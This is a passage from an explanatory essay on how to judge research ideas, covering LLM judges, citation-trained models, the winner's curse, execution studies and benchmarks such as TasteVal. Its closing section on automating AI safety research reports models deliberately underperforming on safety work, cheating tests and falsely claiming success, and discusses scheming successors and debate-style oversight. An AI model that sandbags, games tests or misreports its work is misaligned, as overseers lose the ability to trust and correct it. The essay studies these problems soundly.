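Leniency was only part of the models' problem, because the severe prompt made them approve fewer sound proposals as well as fewer unsound ones. The researchers approved fewer unsound proposals than the models given that prompt, and more than twice as many sound ones.

The models did detect gross errors. When Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer tested the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. A separate system that searched the literature before judging approved about two thirds of unsound proposals, even at its strictest reported setting. The test doesn't include models released since mid-2026. Anyone using a newer model as a filter would need to test it on labelled proposals first, because the best prompt for one model was among the worst for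 another. The severe prompt made Claude Opus 4.6 a better judge but GPT-5.4 a worse one.

### Learning from citations

A developer who doesn't trust a prompted model to judge new work can train a judge on past decisions. Science has a long record of these, including citations, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. From 2.1 million papers, they made 720,341 pairs, matched by field and date, in which one paper had far more citations. A language model read both papers' titles, abstracts and dates, reasoned about them, and received a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

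The trained models, called Scientific Judge, were tested on 1,000 new pairs. A model got credit for a pair only if it chose correctly in both orders, so guessing would score about 25%. Training raised the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter model from 69.7% to 82.7%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% without this training. The 1.1-point difference is too small to mean much on 1,000 pairs, but the trained model has the advantage of being much smaller.

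The model's training also carried over to other tests. It scored 83.1% on papers published in 2025, after the period its training pairs covered, and 88.5% at predicting which of two conference submissions had the higher review scores. Training still helped when both papers had links to the same faculty member or covered very similar topics, so the model wasn't just recognizing famous laboratories or fashionable subjects.

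Tong and colleagues then used a small version of Scientific Judge to train a model that proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, the model wrote several ideas, the judge compared every pair, and each idea's reward was the share of comparisons it won. After training, a panel of three other language models preferred the new ideas to the untrained model's ideas 81.5% of the time. When an ordinary model with no citation training supplied the rewards, the figure was 73.0%. Most of the improvement therefore did not depend on training the judge on citations, which added 8.5 percentage points. Nobody carried out the ideas, so the evidence consists entirely of language models' opinions.

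### Learning from journals

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object that citations arrive years after an idea and depend partly on the author's contacts, so they used journal prestige instead. Experts sorted the journals in eight fields into four tiers. The researchers reduced each article to a short pitch with the research question and theory but no methods, results or names, and trained models to predict the journal's tier from the pitch. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

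The best model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. In management, the researchers also recruited 48 journal editors and editorial board members and 174 junior researchers:

| Judge of 120 management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best trained model | 59.2% |
| Majority vote of editors and board members, leaving out ties | 41.6% |
| Majority vote of junior researchers, leaving out ties | 40.8% |
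| Average of 11 leading models from early 2026 | 31.1% |

The trained model was trained on 4,479 management pitches labelled with the right answer, while the editors rated eight pitches each and the leading models had only instructions. Part of its advantage therefore came from learning how the four labels were used. Six of the 11 leading models never put a pitch in the lowest tier, although a quarter of the pitches belonged there. When asked which of two pitches came from the better journal, a trained model scored 84.3% and the best leading model 78.7%, a gap of about 6 points, compared with 28 in the table.

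The trained models' confidence also indicated when they were likely to be right. Across the eight fields, they were correct 94.6% of the time on the 10% of pitches where their confidence was highest. Gong and colleagues therefore suggest using the models to sort the easy cases and sending the rest to people.

### Merit or habit

Both projects describe what their models learned as scientific taste. The models may instead have learned what a field tends to cite and publish, which only partly overlaps with taste. An editor may accept a paper because its question is important, or because its theory section suits the journal.

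Untrained versions of Gong and colleagues' models scored near chance, but this doesn't rule out that the trained models relied on surface cues. Gong and colleagues argue that the untrained versions would have done better if surface cues were enough. However, an untrained model may recognize that a pitch borrows a theory from sociology and still need training to learn which tier publishes such papers.

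Their other tests gave mixed results. When they shortened the management pitches to brief statements of the idea, a large trained model's accuracy fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%, so it had learned more than phrasing. A small model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.3%. Models trained on management averaged only 32% to 38% in the other seven fields, so most of what they had learned applied only to management. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 was less accurate on recent ones and rated too many of them exceptional. A better test would train a model on some journals in each tier and test it on others. If accuracy collapsed, the model had learned to recognize journals.

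The citation judge has a similar difficulty. In a sample of its reasoning, it correctly favours a paper on training algorithms over one on generating data, on the grounds that algorithms stay relevant for longer and so gather more citations. That is sensible for predicting citations, but a paper that settles a small question for good may attract few. A judge trained on citations in 1880 would have ranked Gregor Mendel's work near the bottom. Success at predicting review scores doesn't remove the doubt, because reviewers and citing authors work in the same field and share many habits.

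Neither project shows that its model can recognize merit that the field has missed. No experiment on these labels alone could show it, because when the model is right and the field is wrong, the labels count the model's answer as an error. Gong and colleagues call journal tiers a proxy and warn that a model may inherit the institutions' preference for incremental work. A funder can use such a model to estimate how the chess proposal would fare at a leading conference, but should not use it to look for proposals that conferences wrongly reject.

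### Choosing the highest score

A judge that is right on average can still mislead a funder who picks the proposal with the highest score. The winner is usually a good proposal that the judge also overrated, and the more proposals there are, the more overrated the winner tends to be. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size:

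overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here h² is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real quality, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ grows with the number of candidates, from 1.54 for 10 candidates to 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

Suppose proposals have an average quality of 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge adds a random error that also has a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the scores, σ, is then about 1.41, and half their variance comes from quality, so h² is 0.5.

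| Number of proposals | Winner's score | Winner's true quality | Quality of the best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 6.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 8.5 | 6.8 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 7.3 | 8.2 |

Selection still helps here, since the winner from a thousand proposals is better than the winner from ten, but only half of the winner's apparent lead over an average proposal is real. A fresh judge with independent errors would, on average, score the winner at its true quality, 7.3. Averaging the scores of ten such judges before choosing would raise the winner's true quality to about 8.1.

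Systematic errors are worse than random ones. Suppose one proposal in a hundred is otherwise ordinary but uses a phrase that makes the judge add 5 points. Among a thousand proposals, about ten will use the phrase, and one of those will almost certainly win with a score of around 12. Its true quality will be about 6.1, so the funder would have done better to choose from only a hundred proposals without the phrase. Averaging ten judges won't help if they all add points for the phrase. Training a model against such a judge is worse still, because the phrase earns rewards and soon appears in every proposal.

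A similar effect occurs when a system tests changes to itself and keeps those that seem to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by 1 point, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The change will seem to help 16% of the time, and in those cases the measured improvement will average about half a point.

These numbers are invented, but *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports the same kind of problem in programming, where tests can show which answers work. The experiment used 1,920 candidate programs, 16 for each problem, and judges that saw no reference answer. Even without any training, picking the highest-scoring program created a gap between the judges' scores and the test results. Whether the scores were too high or too low depended on how strict the prompt was. On competition mathematics, a judge's approval rate exceeded the share of correct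 answers by 14 percentage points with a strict prompt and 29 with a lenient one.

Asking the judge to commit to its own solution before judging made it more accurate if it could solve the problem. A model too small to solve the problems became less accurate. This method can't be used to judge research plans, because the judge has no solution to commit to.

### When the candidates are alike

The calculation for a thousand proposals assumes a thousand different ideas. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found much less variety. They gave language models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 responses to each from every model, and measured how similar the responses were in meaning on a scale where 1 is identical. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' responses was between 0.71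 and 0.82. Two models gave exactly the same motto for a social media page about success, and most responses to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) challenges these measurements. Two replies to the same request share a subject and a format, so they will look similar even if their ideas differ. Of the pairs with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the sameness is real. However, Jiang and colleagues had no human answers to compare it with. Schaeffer and colleagues also repeated the metaphor request with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the responses, and the rest used many rarer comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier.

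*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) compares answers from 23 models with people's answers in 13 languages. The models' answers were more alike than people's in every language. The average similarity was 0.86 between two answers from the same model, 0.75 between answers from different models, and about 0.66 between answers from two people. Switching models therefore adds variety, but less than asking another person does.

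Counting ideas instead of texts helps show how varied a model's responses are. Tan and colleagues group responses by meaning and calculate the entropy of the groups, which is high when the responses are spread evenly over many ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues convert entropy into an effective number of ideas. If eight of ten proposals share one idea and the other two each have their own, the effective number is about 1.9. In a small test by Tan and colleagues, entropy agreed moderately well with people's judgments of which of two models had the wider range of ideas (kappa = 0.56). Entropy doesn't measure quality, so ten nonsensical responses would get the highest possible score if each were different.

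The winner's curse is worse when many proposals share the same idea. Suppose the thousand proposals are a hundred versions of each of ten ideas, and the judge's errors depend on the wording. The judge then has a hundred chances to overrate each idea. The winner would score about 9.2, close to the 9.6 expected from a thousand separate ideas, but its true quality would be about 6.4 rather than 7.3.

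Judges can be similar to each other too, which makes a panel of models less useful than its size suggests. The trained management models agreed with each other far more than the editors did, with kappas of 0.50 to 0.60 for the models and 0.05 for the editors. Combining three of the models worked worse than using the best one alone. Jiang and colleagues collected ratings from 25 people for each response and found that reward models and LLM judges matched people least well where people's preferences differed, even when the responses were about equally good overall.

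Developers can easily change the prompt, which Schaeffer and colleagues found reliably made responses more diverse. A funder could also group proposals by idea and have the judge compare one from each group. The judge would then no longer have a hundred chances to overrate each idea, but grouping doesn't correct a preference that the judge applies to every idea, such as a liking for detail.

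## Judging work by its later results

A funder who trusts neither her reviewers nor an automated judge can evaluate the chess experiment by what happens afterwards instead of by opinion. She can fund it and look at the results, or wait to see how many researchers build on it or whether other people arrive at the same idea on their own.

Being the first to have an idea and influencing others with it are separate achievements. Mendel was the first to work out how pea plants inherit their traits, but he had almost no influence on biology until other scientists found the same laws in 1900, 16 years after he died. Dasgupta's *A Cognitive Historical Approach to Creativity* treats creativity as both a historical and a mental process, and considers the people who use a new idea as well as the person who had it. Boden's H-creativity requires only that nobody had the idea before. *Quantifying Creativity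 in Art Networks* (2015) instead requires a product to be novel and "of value or influential", so influence can take the place of value.

### Carrying out 43 ideas

The best evidence on what happens when people carry out machine-written ideas comes from two studies at Stanford University. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 researchers in natural language processing. Forty-nine of them wrote one idea each, on topics such as reducing bias or making models better at mathematics. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models, because such experiments are cheap to run.

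For each topic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote 4,000 short ideas, of which only about 200 were distinct. It then compared the distinct ones in a tournament to choose the best. The researchers had a model rewrite all the human and machine ideas in the same style, and 79 reviewers scored them from 1 to 10 without knowing whether each idea came from a person or a machine.

The reviewers gave the machine's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall scores were about the same, at 4.85 for the machine's ideas and 4.68 for the human ones. The human writers had ten days, and on average they ranked their idea in about the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the machine's ideas were not being compared with their best work.

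The reviewers also often disagreed with each other. When Si and colleagues used half the reviewers to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at NeurIPS in 2021 agreed 66% of the time on the same measure.

In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each carry out one of the ideas, chosen at random from the topics they preferred. Nineteen got a human's idea and 24 got a machine's. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers about the results. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself. A new group of 58 reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

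| Average score | Human ideas, on paper | Human ideas, carried out | Machine ideas, on paper | Machine ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The scores of the machine's ideas fell much more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The machine's ideas also ended up scoring lower than the human ones, but with only 43 projects, that final difference could be due to chance.

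Some of the fall would probably have happened without any experiments. The 24 machine ideas in the second study had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with about 5.5 for all the machine's ideas in the first. If that extra half point was luck, new reviewers would have scored these ideas about half a point lower anyway. That would still leave well over a point of the 1.9-point fall unexplained.

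One cause was that the machine planned experiments that were impractical to run. It proposed recruiting native speakers to rate the results of an idea about adapting answers to different cultures, and a reviewer called this a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the idea used an LLM judge instead, and a later reviewer complained that nobody had checked the results by hand. Researchers made the same change to six machine-written ideas in total and to none of the ideas written by people, but excluding those six did not change the conclusions.

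The larger cause seems to be that the first reviewers had to guess whether an idea would work. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and scored the idea assuming the experiments would succeed. Reviewers in the second study could see that a method barely beat a simple alternative. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing requirements, which the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked.

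The fall in novelty scores is odd, because running an experiment does not change whether anyone had the idea before. The second reviewers may have known of earlier work that the first ones missed. They may also have been less willing to call an idea original after seeing it fail, in which case their novelty scores partly measured how well the idea worked.

Scores for the written proposals were a poor guide to scores after the work was done. For most qualities the two were only weakly correlated, and the machine ideas that had excited the first reviewers most tended to excite the second reviewers less. The final scores drew on better evidence but were still opinions. The method is also labor-intensive. At 103 hours per proposal, one person would need about 50 working years to carry out a thousand.

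### TasteVal

AI systems can now do much of that work, which makes it easier to test judgement by its results. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test how well experiments are designed and their results interpreted, two parts of research taste that they call experimental taste.

TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the results, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so a Researcher gains nothing from being a better programmer. Each attempt can use one H100, a powerful processor for AI work, for up to 40 hours within a 120-hour period.

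Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked through the same Coder without AI help in designing experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard. The score is a ratio:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed / computing time the model needed

The multiplier is the time the expert took to reach a result divided by the time the model took to reach the same result. If the expert's final result took 40 hours and the model matched it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model never matches the expert's final result, the comparison uses the model's final result. An older model, o1, scored 0.07 because the expert needed only about three hours to match what o1 achieved in 40.

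The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers differed enormously between them, but even its lower end is above the human standard. Opus 5.5 declined to attempt one task, but excluding that task from every model's score made little difference. Its attempts cost $282 on average, including the processor, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

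Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. Their final results relative to the expert's, ignoring computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of speeding up. Both can be true because, when progress is slow, a slightly better choice of experiments can save a lot of computing time. Suppose an expert's score rises from 95 to 100 between hours 20 and 40. A model that reaches 100 at hour 20 gets a multiplier of 2, but is only 5 points ahead of the expert at that time.

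### Improving a score

Someone could do well on TasteVal without having what most scientists mean by taste. Jaffe and Sherburn choose the problem and supply a quick, reliable score, so the Researcher only has to find efficient ways to raise it. In the chess proposal, the equivalent would be starting after someone else had decided the experiment was worth doing and had built a good test of whether a model admits its mistakes.

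Jaffe and Sherburn hid the ready-made score in four of the tasks to find out how much it helps. The Researcher knew that a score existed but not how to calculate it, so it had to build its own measure of progress. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the fall could be chance. The human experts had also never tried the harder version, so the 0.54 comes from comparing a model without the score to people who had it. Still, a fall of about half is roughly what one would expect if deciding what to measure is much of what makes research difficult.

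The models also showed little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model search the literature and classify 540 of the submissions. Many adjusted a known recipe, others combined several known methods, and a few changed a method's structure. None contained a component that was new to the literature. A search through about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful attempts found no new components either.

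This is weaker evidence against the models than it seems, because the human experts didn't invent anything either. About 72% of their submissions combined known methods, 20% adjusted a known recipe, and 8% changed a method's structure. Forty hours on one processor may be too little for inventing a method to help, or the tasks may not require invention.

The experts did seem better at knowing when a result meant something. The strongest ones first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Any scientist would recognize checking for noise as part of taste, but a model can apparently neglect it and still do well on TasteVal.

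The objection is right that TasteVal doesn't measure the choice of problem, as Jaffe and Sherburn say themselves. But it is overstated if it implies that TasteVal measures only patience. The Researcher has to decide which of many possible experiments to spend its hours on, and the results show whether it decided well, without any panel's opinion entering into the score.

### Designing a study and choosing its question

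A test in political science separates the two skills. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) describes SnyderBench, in which 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote 15 proposals for studies of cause and effect in American politics. The proposals competed with highly cited papers, condensed to look like proposals, by the political economist Jim Snyder, who had supervised Hall's doctorate.

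Doctoral students and AI graders saw one proposal of each kind, without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its own question more convincingly. They also judged which study would teach people more about something important, assuming nobody knew the answer yet. A model's score was how often it beat Snyder.

GPT-4 won on design only 9% of the time, but nearly all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder more than half the time. Older models tended to compare states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, which makes it hard to tell whether the policy caused the difference. The newer ones looked for natural experiments, in which some accident divides people or places almost at random. Most models still lost on the importance of the question.

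The papers were selected partly because of Snyder's later influence, but the scores are opinions about untested proposals. This matters most for the designs, because Snyder had to find existing data and make his method work on them. A model can describe a perfect natural experiment without checking whether the records survive, and nobody ran the model's study. The machine ideas at Stanford also looked better before anyone tried them. In addition, some of Snyder's papers are decades old, and political scientists have since become stricter about causal evidence.

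The result on questions has a different weakness: the human graders showed no consistent agreement about which questions were better. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a question in political science is a meaningful target, or whether people value a question partly because a person asked it. But if every grader had chosen at random, the models would have won about half the time. They lost more often than that, which suggests either that the graders share a weak preference that is hard to see in any two of them, or that most of the pattern came from the AI graders.

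### Matching what researchers publish next

Another way to judge a choice of research question is to see whether other researchers choose it too. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and had them write more than 90,000 proposals. It then compared the proposals with 11,566 papers that people published in the same areas between January and August 2026.

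The comparison has two parts. Citation matching measures how much the proposals and the human papers draw on the same earlier work. For idea matching, a language model summarizes each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. It then compares each human paper with the five most similar proposals and records the headings under which at least one proposal matches the paper.

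Matches on rare features count for more. If p is the share of human papers that match a similar human paper on some heading, the weight of that heading is

w = −log₂ p

Suppose half of the human papers match on type of contribution, a quarter on problem, a quarter on motivation, an eighth on approach and a sixteenth on research plan. The weights are then 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4, which add up to 12. A paper scores 3/12, or 25%, if the proposals match it on contribution and problem, and 7/12, or 58%, if they match it on approach and plan. The final score is the average over all the human papers.

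When Zhong and colleagues scored human papers against one another, idea matching was only 10.5% to 13.9%, depending on the area. The agents averaged just 18% of that human level, or roughly 2% in absolute terms, and reached 26% of the human level for citations. They often identified the same problems as people but seldom proposed the same approaches or plans. Having more agents write proposals helped at first, but the gains stopped well below the human level.

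The human papers had some advantages. Their authors could respond to events in 2026, such as the release of a new model, so they could end up working on the same idea for a reason no agent knew about. They also had months to improve or drop their first ideas, and many weak ones never became papers. A fairer comparison would give people the same literature and ask for proposals straight away.

More strangely, newer models did worse. On machine learning systems, when the agents could read each other's work, Llama 4 Scout from April 2025 scored 5.95% for ideas and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from July 2026 scored 2.32%, even though the newer model's training data might have included some of the 2026 papers. Both are small, inexpensive models, so their scores are not a fair measure of what the leading models can do. But if a much older model scores more than twice as high, either taste has declined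 or the score depends on something else, such as how ordinary a proposal is.

The most serious difficulty is that IdeaTaste penalizes an idea nobody else had. The chess proposal would get no credit for its approach if no one published anything like it in 2026, whether because it was foolish or ahead of its time. Zhong and colleagues checked this by asking experts to compare proposals and papers without knowing which were which. The proposals that matched no human paper got the lowest ratings, and machine proposals as a whole did worst on expected success. So most of the unmatched ideas were probably weak. But a few could still have been excellent, since these ratings are averages, and experts may dislike the same unfamiliar ideas that their field neglects.

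A close match doesn't necessarily make a proposal worth funding either. If three other groups are about to publish the chess experiment, proposing it shows sound judgement, but paying for a fourth version would add little.

### Counting citations

Judging work by its influence on later work can give credit to an idea that nobody else would have had. Influence is usually measured by citations, and a small test called TastyBench measured how well models could predict how quickly papers would gather them. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models to reason by their average monthly citations over the first 15 months. Models read a summary of each paper's idea, without its results, and chose between papers in pairs. The score was the correlation between the ranking from these choices and the citation ranking.

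Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all from 2025, did about equally badly, even when told that only citations mattered. Models trained on citations have done far better on pairs of papers with very different counts. TastyBench was harder because its papers came from one narrow area and all had at least 20 citations, which excluded the obvious failures. A summary may also leave out the technical details that a paper's success depends on.

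Citations can also be used to test the judges. In 2011, Jordanous had two people assess five creative programs after hearing a seven-minute talk about each. In *The longer term value of creativity judgements in computational creativity*, Jordanous (2016) checked whether those judgements had predicted which programs would matter to other researchers. The table gives the programs' scores under SPECS (her 14-component procedure) and the judges' own creativity ranking.

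| Program | SPECS score | Judges' ranking | Citations after five years | Citations by other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARCI, which finds pictures to fit adjectives | 1.25 | 2 | 13 | 5 |
| Story generator | 0.86 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| Poetry generator | 0.83 | Joint 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Soundtrack generator | 0.83 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Collage generator | 0.50 | Joint 4 | 11 | 3 |

Both judges thought the soundtrack generator was the most creative, but it ended up with the fewest citations. SPECS correctly ranked DARCI first, but it ranked the collage generator last, and that system came second in citations. Jordanous found no direct correlation, though she noted some agreement between the early verdicts and later influence.

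Five programs are too few to show much either way. She also had four methods of evaluation and at least two ways of counting citations, so some of the evaluations were likely to match a citation ranking by chance. For example, the poetry generator came first under Colton's creative tripod, and it also comes first in citations if self-citations are excluded.

That choice makes a large difference. Eight of the collage generator's 11 citations came from its own authors, who went on developing The Painting Fool, the well-known program it was part of. The poetry generator had eight citations, all from other people.

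Probably no one cited the poetry generator for its poems, either. A limerick in the paper ends "They left. On the night, she returned." Researchers may have found the method useful while thinking the limerick dreadful. Citations measure a paper's usefulness to other researchers, not a poem's value to readers. They measure that usefulness imperfectly, since people also cite work in passing or to criticize it.

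### Decades of waiting

Five years may be too short to judge a result. In 1982 the materials scientist Dan Shechtman saw a crystal whose atoms formed a regular pattern that never repeats, which was impossible according to the textbooks. His superiors told him to reread the textbooks and later asked him to leave the research group. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel Prizes, said there were no quasicrystals, "only quasi-scientists". Shechtman won the Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2011.

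Shechtman's colleagues knew about his work and rejected it, while Mendel's mostly ignored him. An early verdict would have been wrong in either case. These examples don't show how often such mistakes happen. We know about both men because other scientists eventually accepted their work, and nobody can count the good ideas that were never reconsidered.

Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019) point out that the time an idea needs to prove useful depends on how many people and areas of knowledge it involves. An engineer can find out in an afternoon whether a change makes a program faster, but a new theory of child development may take a generation to test. *The Big Bang of Originality and Effectiveness* argues that a creative act influences later ones indefinitely. Anyone who counts influence therefore has to choose a cutoff date. An early date favours work that suits current fashions, but waiting longer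 means the money has been spent before the results are in.

### Lucky and unlucky results

Even a quick and clear result can mislead someone who wants to know whether a decision was good. The enthusiast gave the chess experiment a 50% chance of showing an effect in other subjects, and the sceptic gave it 5%. If the effect appears, that is strong evidence for the enthusiast's judgement, because he gave that outcome ten times the probability the sceptic did. If it doesn't appear, the result favours the sceptic by less than two to one (95% to 50%), so a single failure is weak evidence about which of them to trust next time.

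Ten similar failures would favour the sceptic by about 600 to one. Results are therefore much more useful for testing a reviewer or a model over many predictions than for settling an argument about one proposal. A funder could ask every reviewer for a probability, record it before the work starts and compare the records after a few years, but this would not resolve disagreements about values.

The funder should also expect some good decisions to fail. An experiment with a 5% chance of success may be well worth $10,000 if success would save millions, yet about 19 out of 20 such experiments will fail. If she rewards reviewers only for successes, they will learn to recommend safe projects.

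Work can't be judged by its later results when it would be too dangerous to let those results happen. Nobody would let an untested AI system prescribe drugs across a hospital just to find out whether it makes fatal mistakes. Doctors could try it on old records or under close supervision, but the system might behave differently once it was working alone. AI safety research has the same problem, because some of the failures that matter most would occur only in situations too dangerous to set up.

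## Supervising AI research that people cannot check directly

Developers have to decide whether to release a new AI system before they know how it would behave in such situations, and they now have AI systems do part of the research behind that decision. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this research could convince every reader and still be badly wrong, even if no AI system tries to sabotage it.

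### A convincing mistake

They imagine a series of AI systems, each more capable than the last. Each system works with human researchers to find out whether its successor is scheming, which means secretly pursuing a goal of its own. The researchers combine the findings into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the successor isn't scheming. If the probability is high enough, developers release the successor and put it to work on the next assessment. The argument that this could go wrong has five premises:

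1. The plan needs safety assessments that are accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. Errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research.
4. Developers can't correct an assessment by trial and error, because acting on a wrong one could be catastrophic.
5. Nobody yet has a method that reliably trains AI systems to do these fuzzy tasks well.

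Sabotage would be another problem. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) reports that OpenAI recently caught its GPT-6 Astra model deliberately underperforming on safety research.

Few critics reject the first premise, but some think the plan requires less than it seems to. Drawing on his experience at Anthropic, Jan Leike (2026) argues in *Alignment is not solved* that people don't have to align a superintelligence (make it do what they intend) themselves. They only have to build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it, which can then do the rest. People would still need to assess that system accurately, so his argument is consistent with the first premise.

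The second premise is more controversial. Leike agrees that alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, but points out that researchers have found ways to measure progress in several areas. For example, one AI system can try to provoke another into bad behaviour while a third scores the result. Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), thinks much empirical alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Similarly, an engineer who commented on the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted online said that engineers testing robots and vehicles can measure whether they tried the relevant situations and whether the machine behaved acceptably in each. He accepted that this doesn't show whether a test is relevant to alignment.

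These critics are probably right that the fuzzy part of the work is smaller than it first appears. But a safety assessment can depend on a single fuzzy judgement, in which case getting everything else right doesn't help much.

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons for the third premise. Training a system on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of the test to the model being tested. They can produce more research than anyone has time to read, and that research may one day contain arguments that nobody can follow.

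Some AI systems already produce misleading work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, mostly on work that was difficult or hard to check. The models skipped the harder parts of a task, reported that they had finished, and wrote summaries that sometimes convinced AI reviewers. He doesn't think they were intentionally sabotaging the work. He gave about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink a great deal within a year, but expected it to persist on tasks where experts often disagree. Somebody caught all of these cases, so we can't tell from them how much misleading work goes unnoticed.

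Another commenter objected that people will know some AI research is poor, even if they can't tell which parts, and will give a million machine-written papers only as much weight as a few thousand human-written ones. On this view, the main drawback is that people learn less from the research than its volume suggests. Whether discounting the papers this way is enough depends on whether they share the same mistakes.

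Charlie Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains the fourth premise by comparing capabilities research with alignment research. A bad idea for making a model more capable will eventually show up in lower test scores or profits, but nobody can release a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then adjust the training. Griffin contributed substantially to the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, so his note isn't independent support.

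Leike would reply that AI systems are improving in small steps, so developers can improve their safeguards as they go. That works if every serious failure first appears in a mild form, but not if a system behaves well until it is capable enough to benefit from behaving badly.

### Dividing a judgement into smaller ones

Researchers have proposed several methods that might undermine the fifth premise. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won. Each system attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, so the person only has to judge the step in dispute. Irving also worked on the Bowkis paper, which raises doubts about debate.

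*Confirmation bias* (2025) explains that recursive reward modelling uses models trained to predict human preferences to give feedback to other models. People might first train one model to check statistics and another to find earlier studies, then use both to help them judge a whole research paper. Their judgements would train a more capable model, which could help with harder tasks.

In iterated amplification, a person splits a question into parts, copies of a model answer the parts, and the person combines the answers. Developers then train a new model to give the combined answer directly. The person can repeat the process with copies of the new model to answer harder questions.

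Suppose somebody has funded the chess experiment and it worked. After training on the chess transcripts, the model admits 60% of its mistakes about cooking and law, up from 30%. A developer wants to know how much this shows about whether the next, more capable model will admit its mistakes. The question divides into smaller ones:

| Smaller question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Did the researchers train the model as they described? | Read the code and run it again |
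| Did admissions rise from 30% to 60%? | Count them |
| Does the model now confess to mistakes it hasn't made? | Look at what it does when it is right |
| Would the effect be as large in a bigger model? | Try several sizes and extend the trend |
| Would the next model admit mistakes that nobody else could detect? | No agreed method |

The last question is hard because the researchers could only count mistakes they already knew about. We can divide it into two further questions. The first is whether the next model could tell which of its mistakes people would detect. Researchers can test current models to forecast this. The second is whether a model that could tell would treat detectable and undetectable mistakes differently. One expert thinks it would not, because the training taught a general habit of honesty. Another thinks that a model rewarded for seeming reliable will learn to confess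 only the mistakes someone would have caught anyway.

The two experts have read the same data and agree about every earlier step. The researchers could plant mistakes that only look undetectable, but a more capable model might detect that they are not, and the experts also disagree about whether it would. TASTE would have counted this disagreement as a difference in expectations, but nobody can get the evidence to settle it until the next model exists.

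If the first expert puts the chance of honesty at 80% and the second puts it at 20%, their answers to the developer's original question will be about as far apart. By dividing the question, they have found where they disagree but have not come closer to agreement. The developer now knows which experiment to run. Bowkis and colleagues also think the method helps as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they call it an open question whether that is true of alignment research. The existing protocols assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part.

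### Experiments with debate

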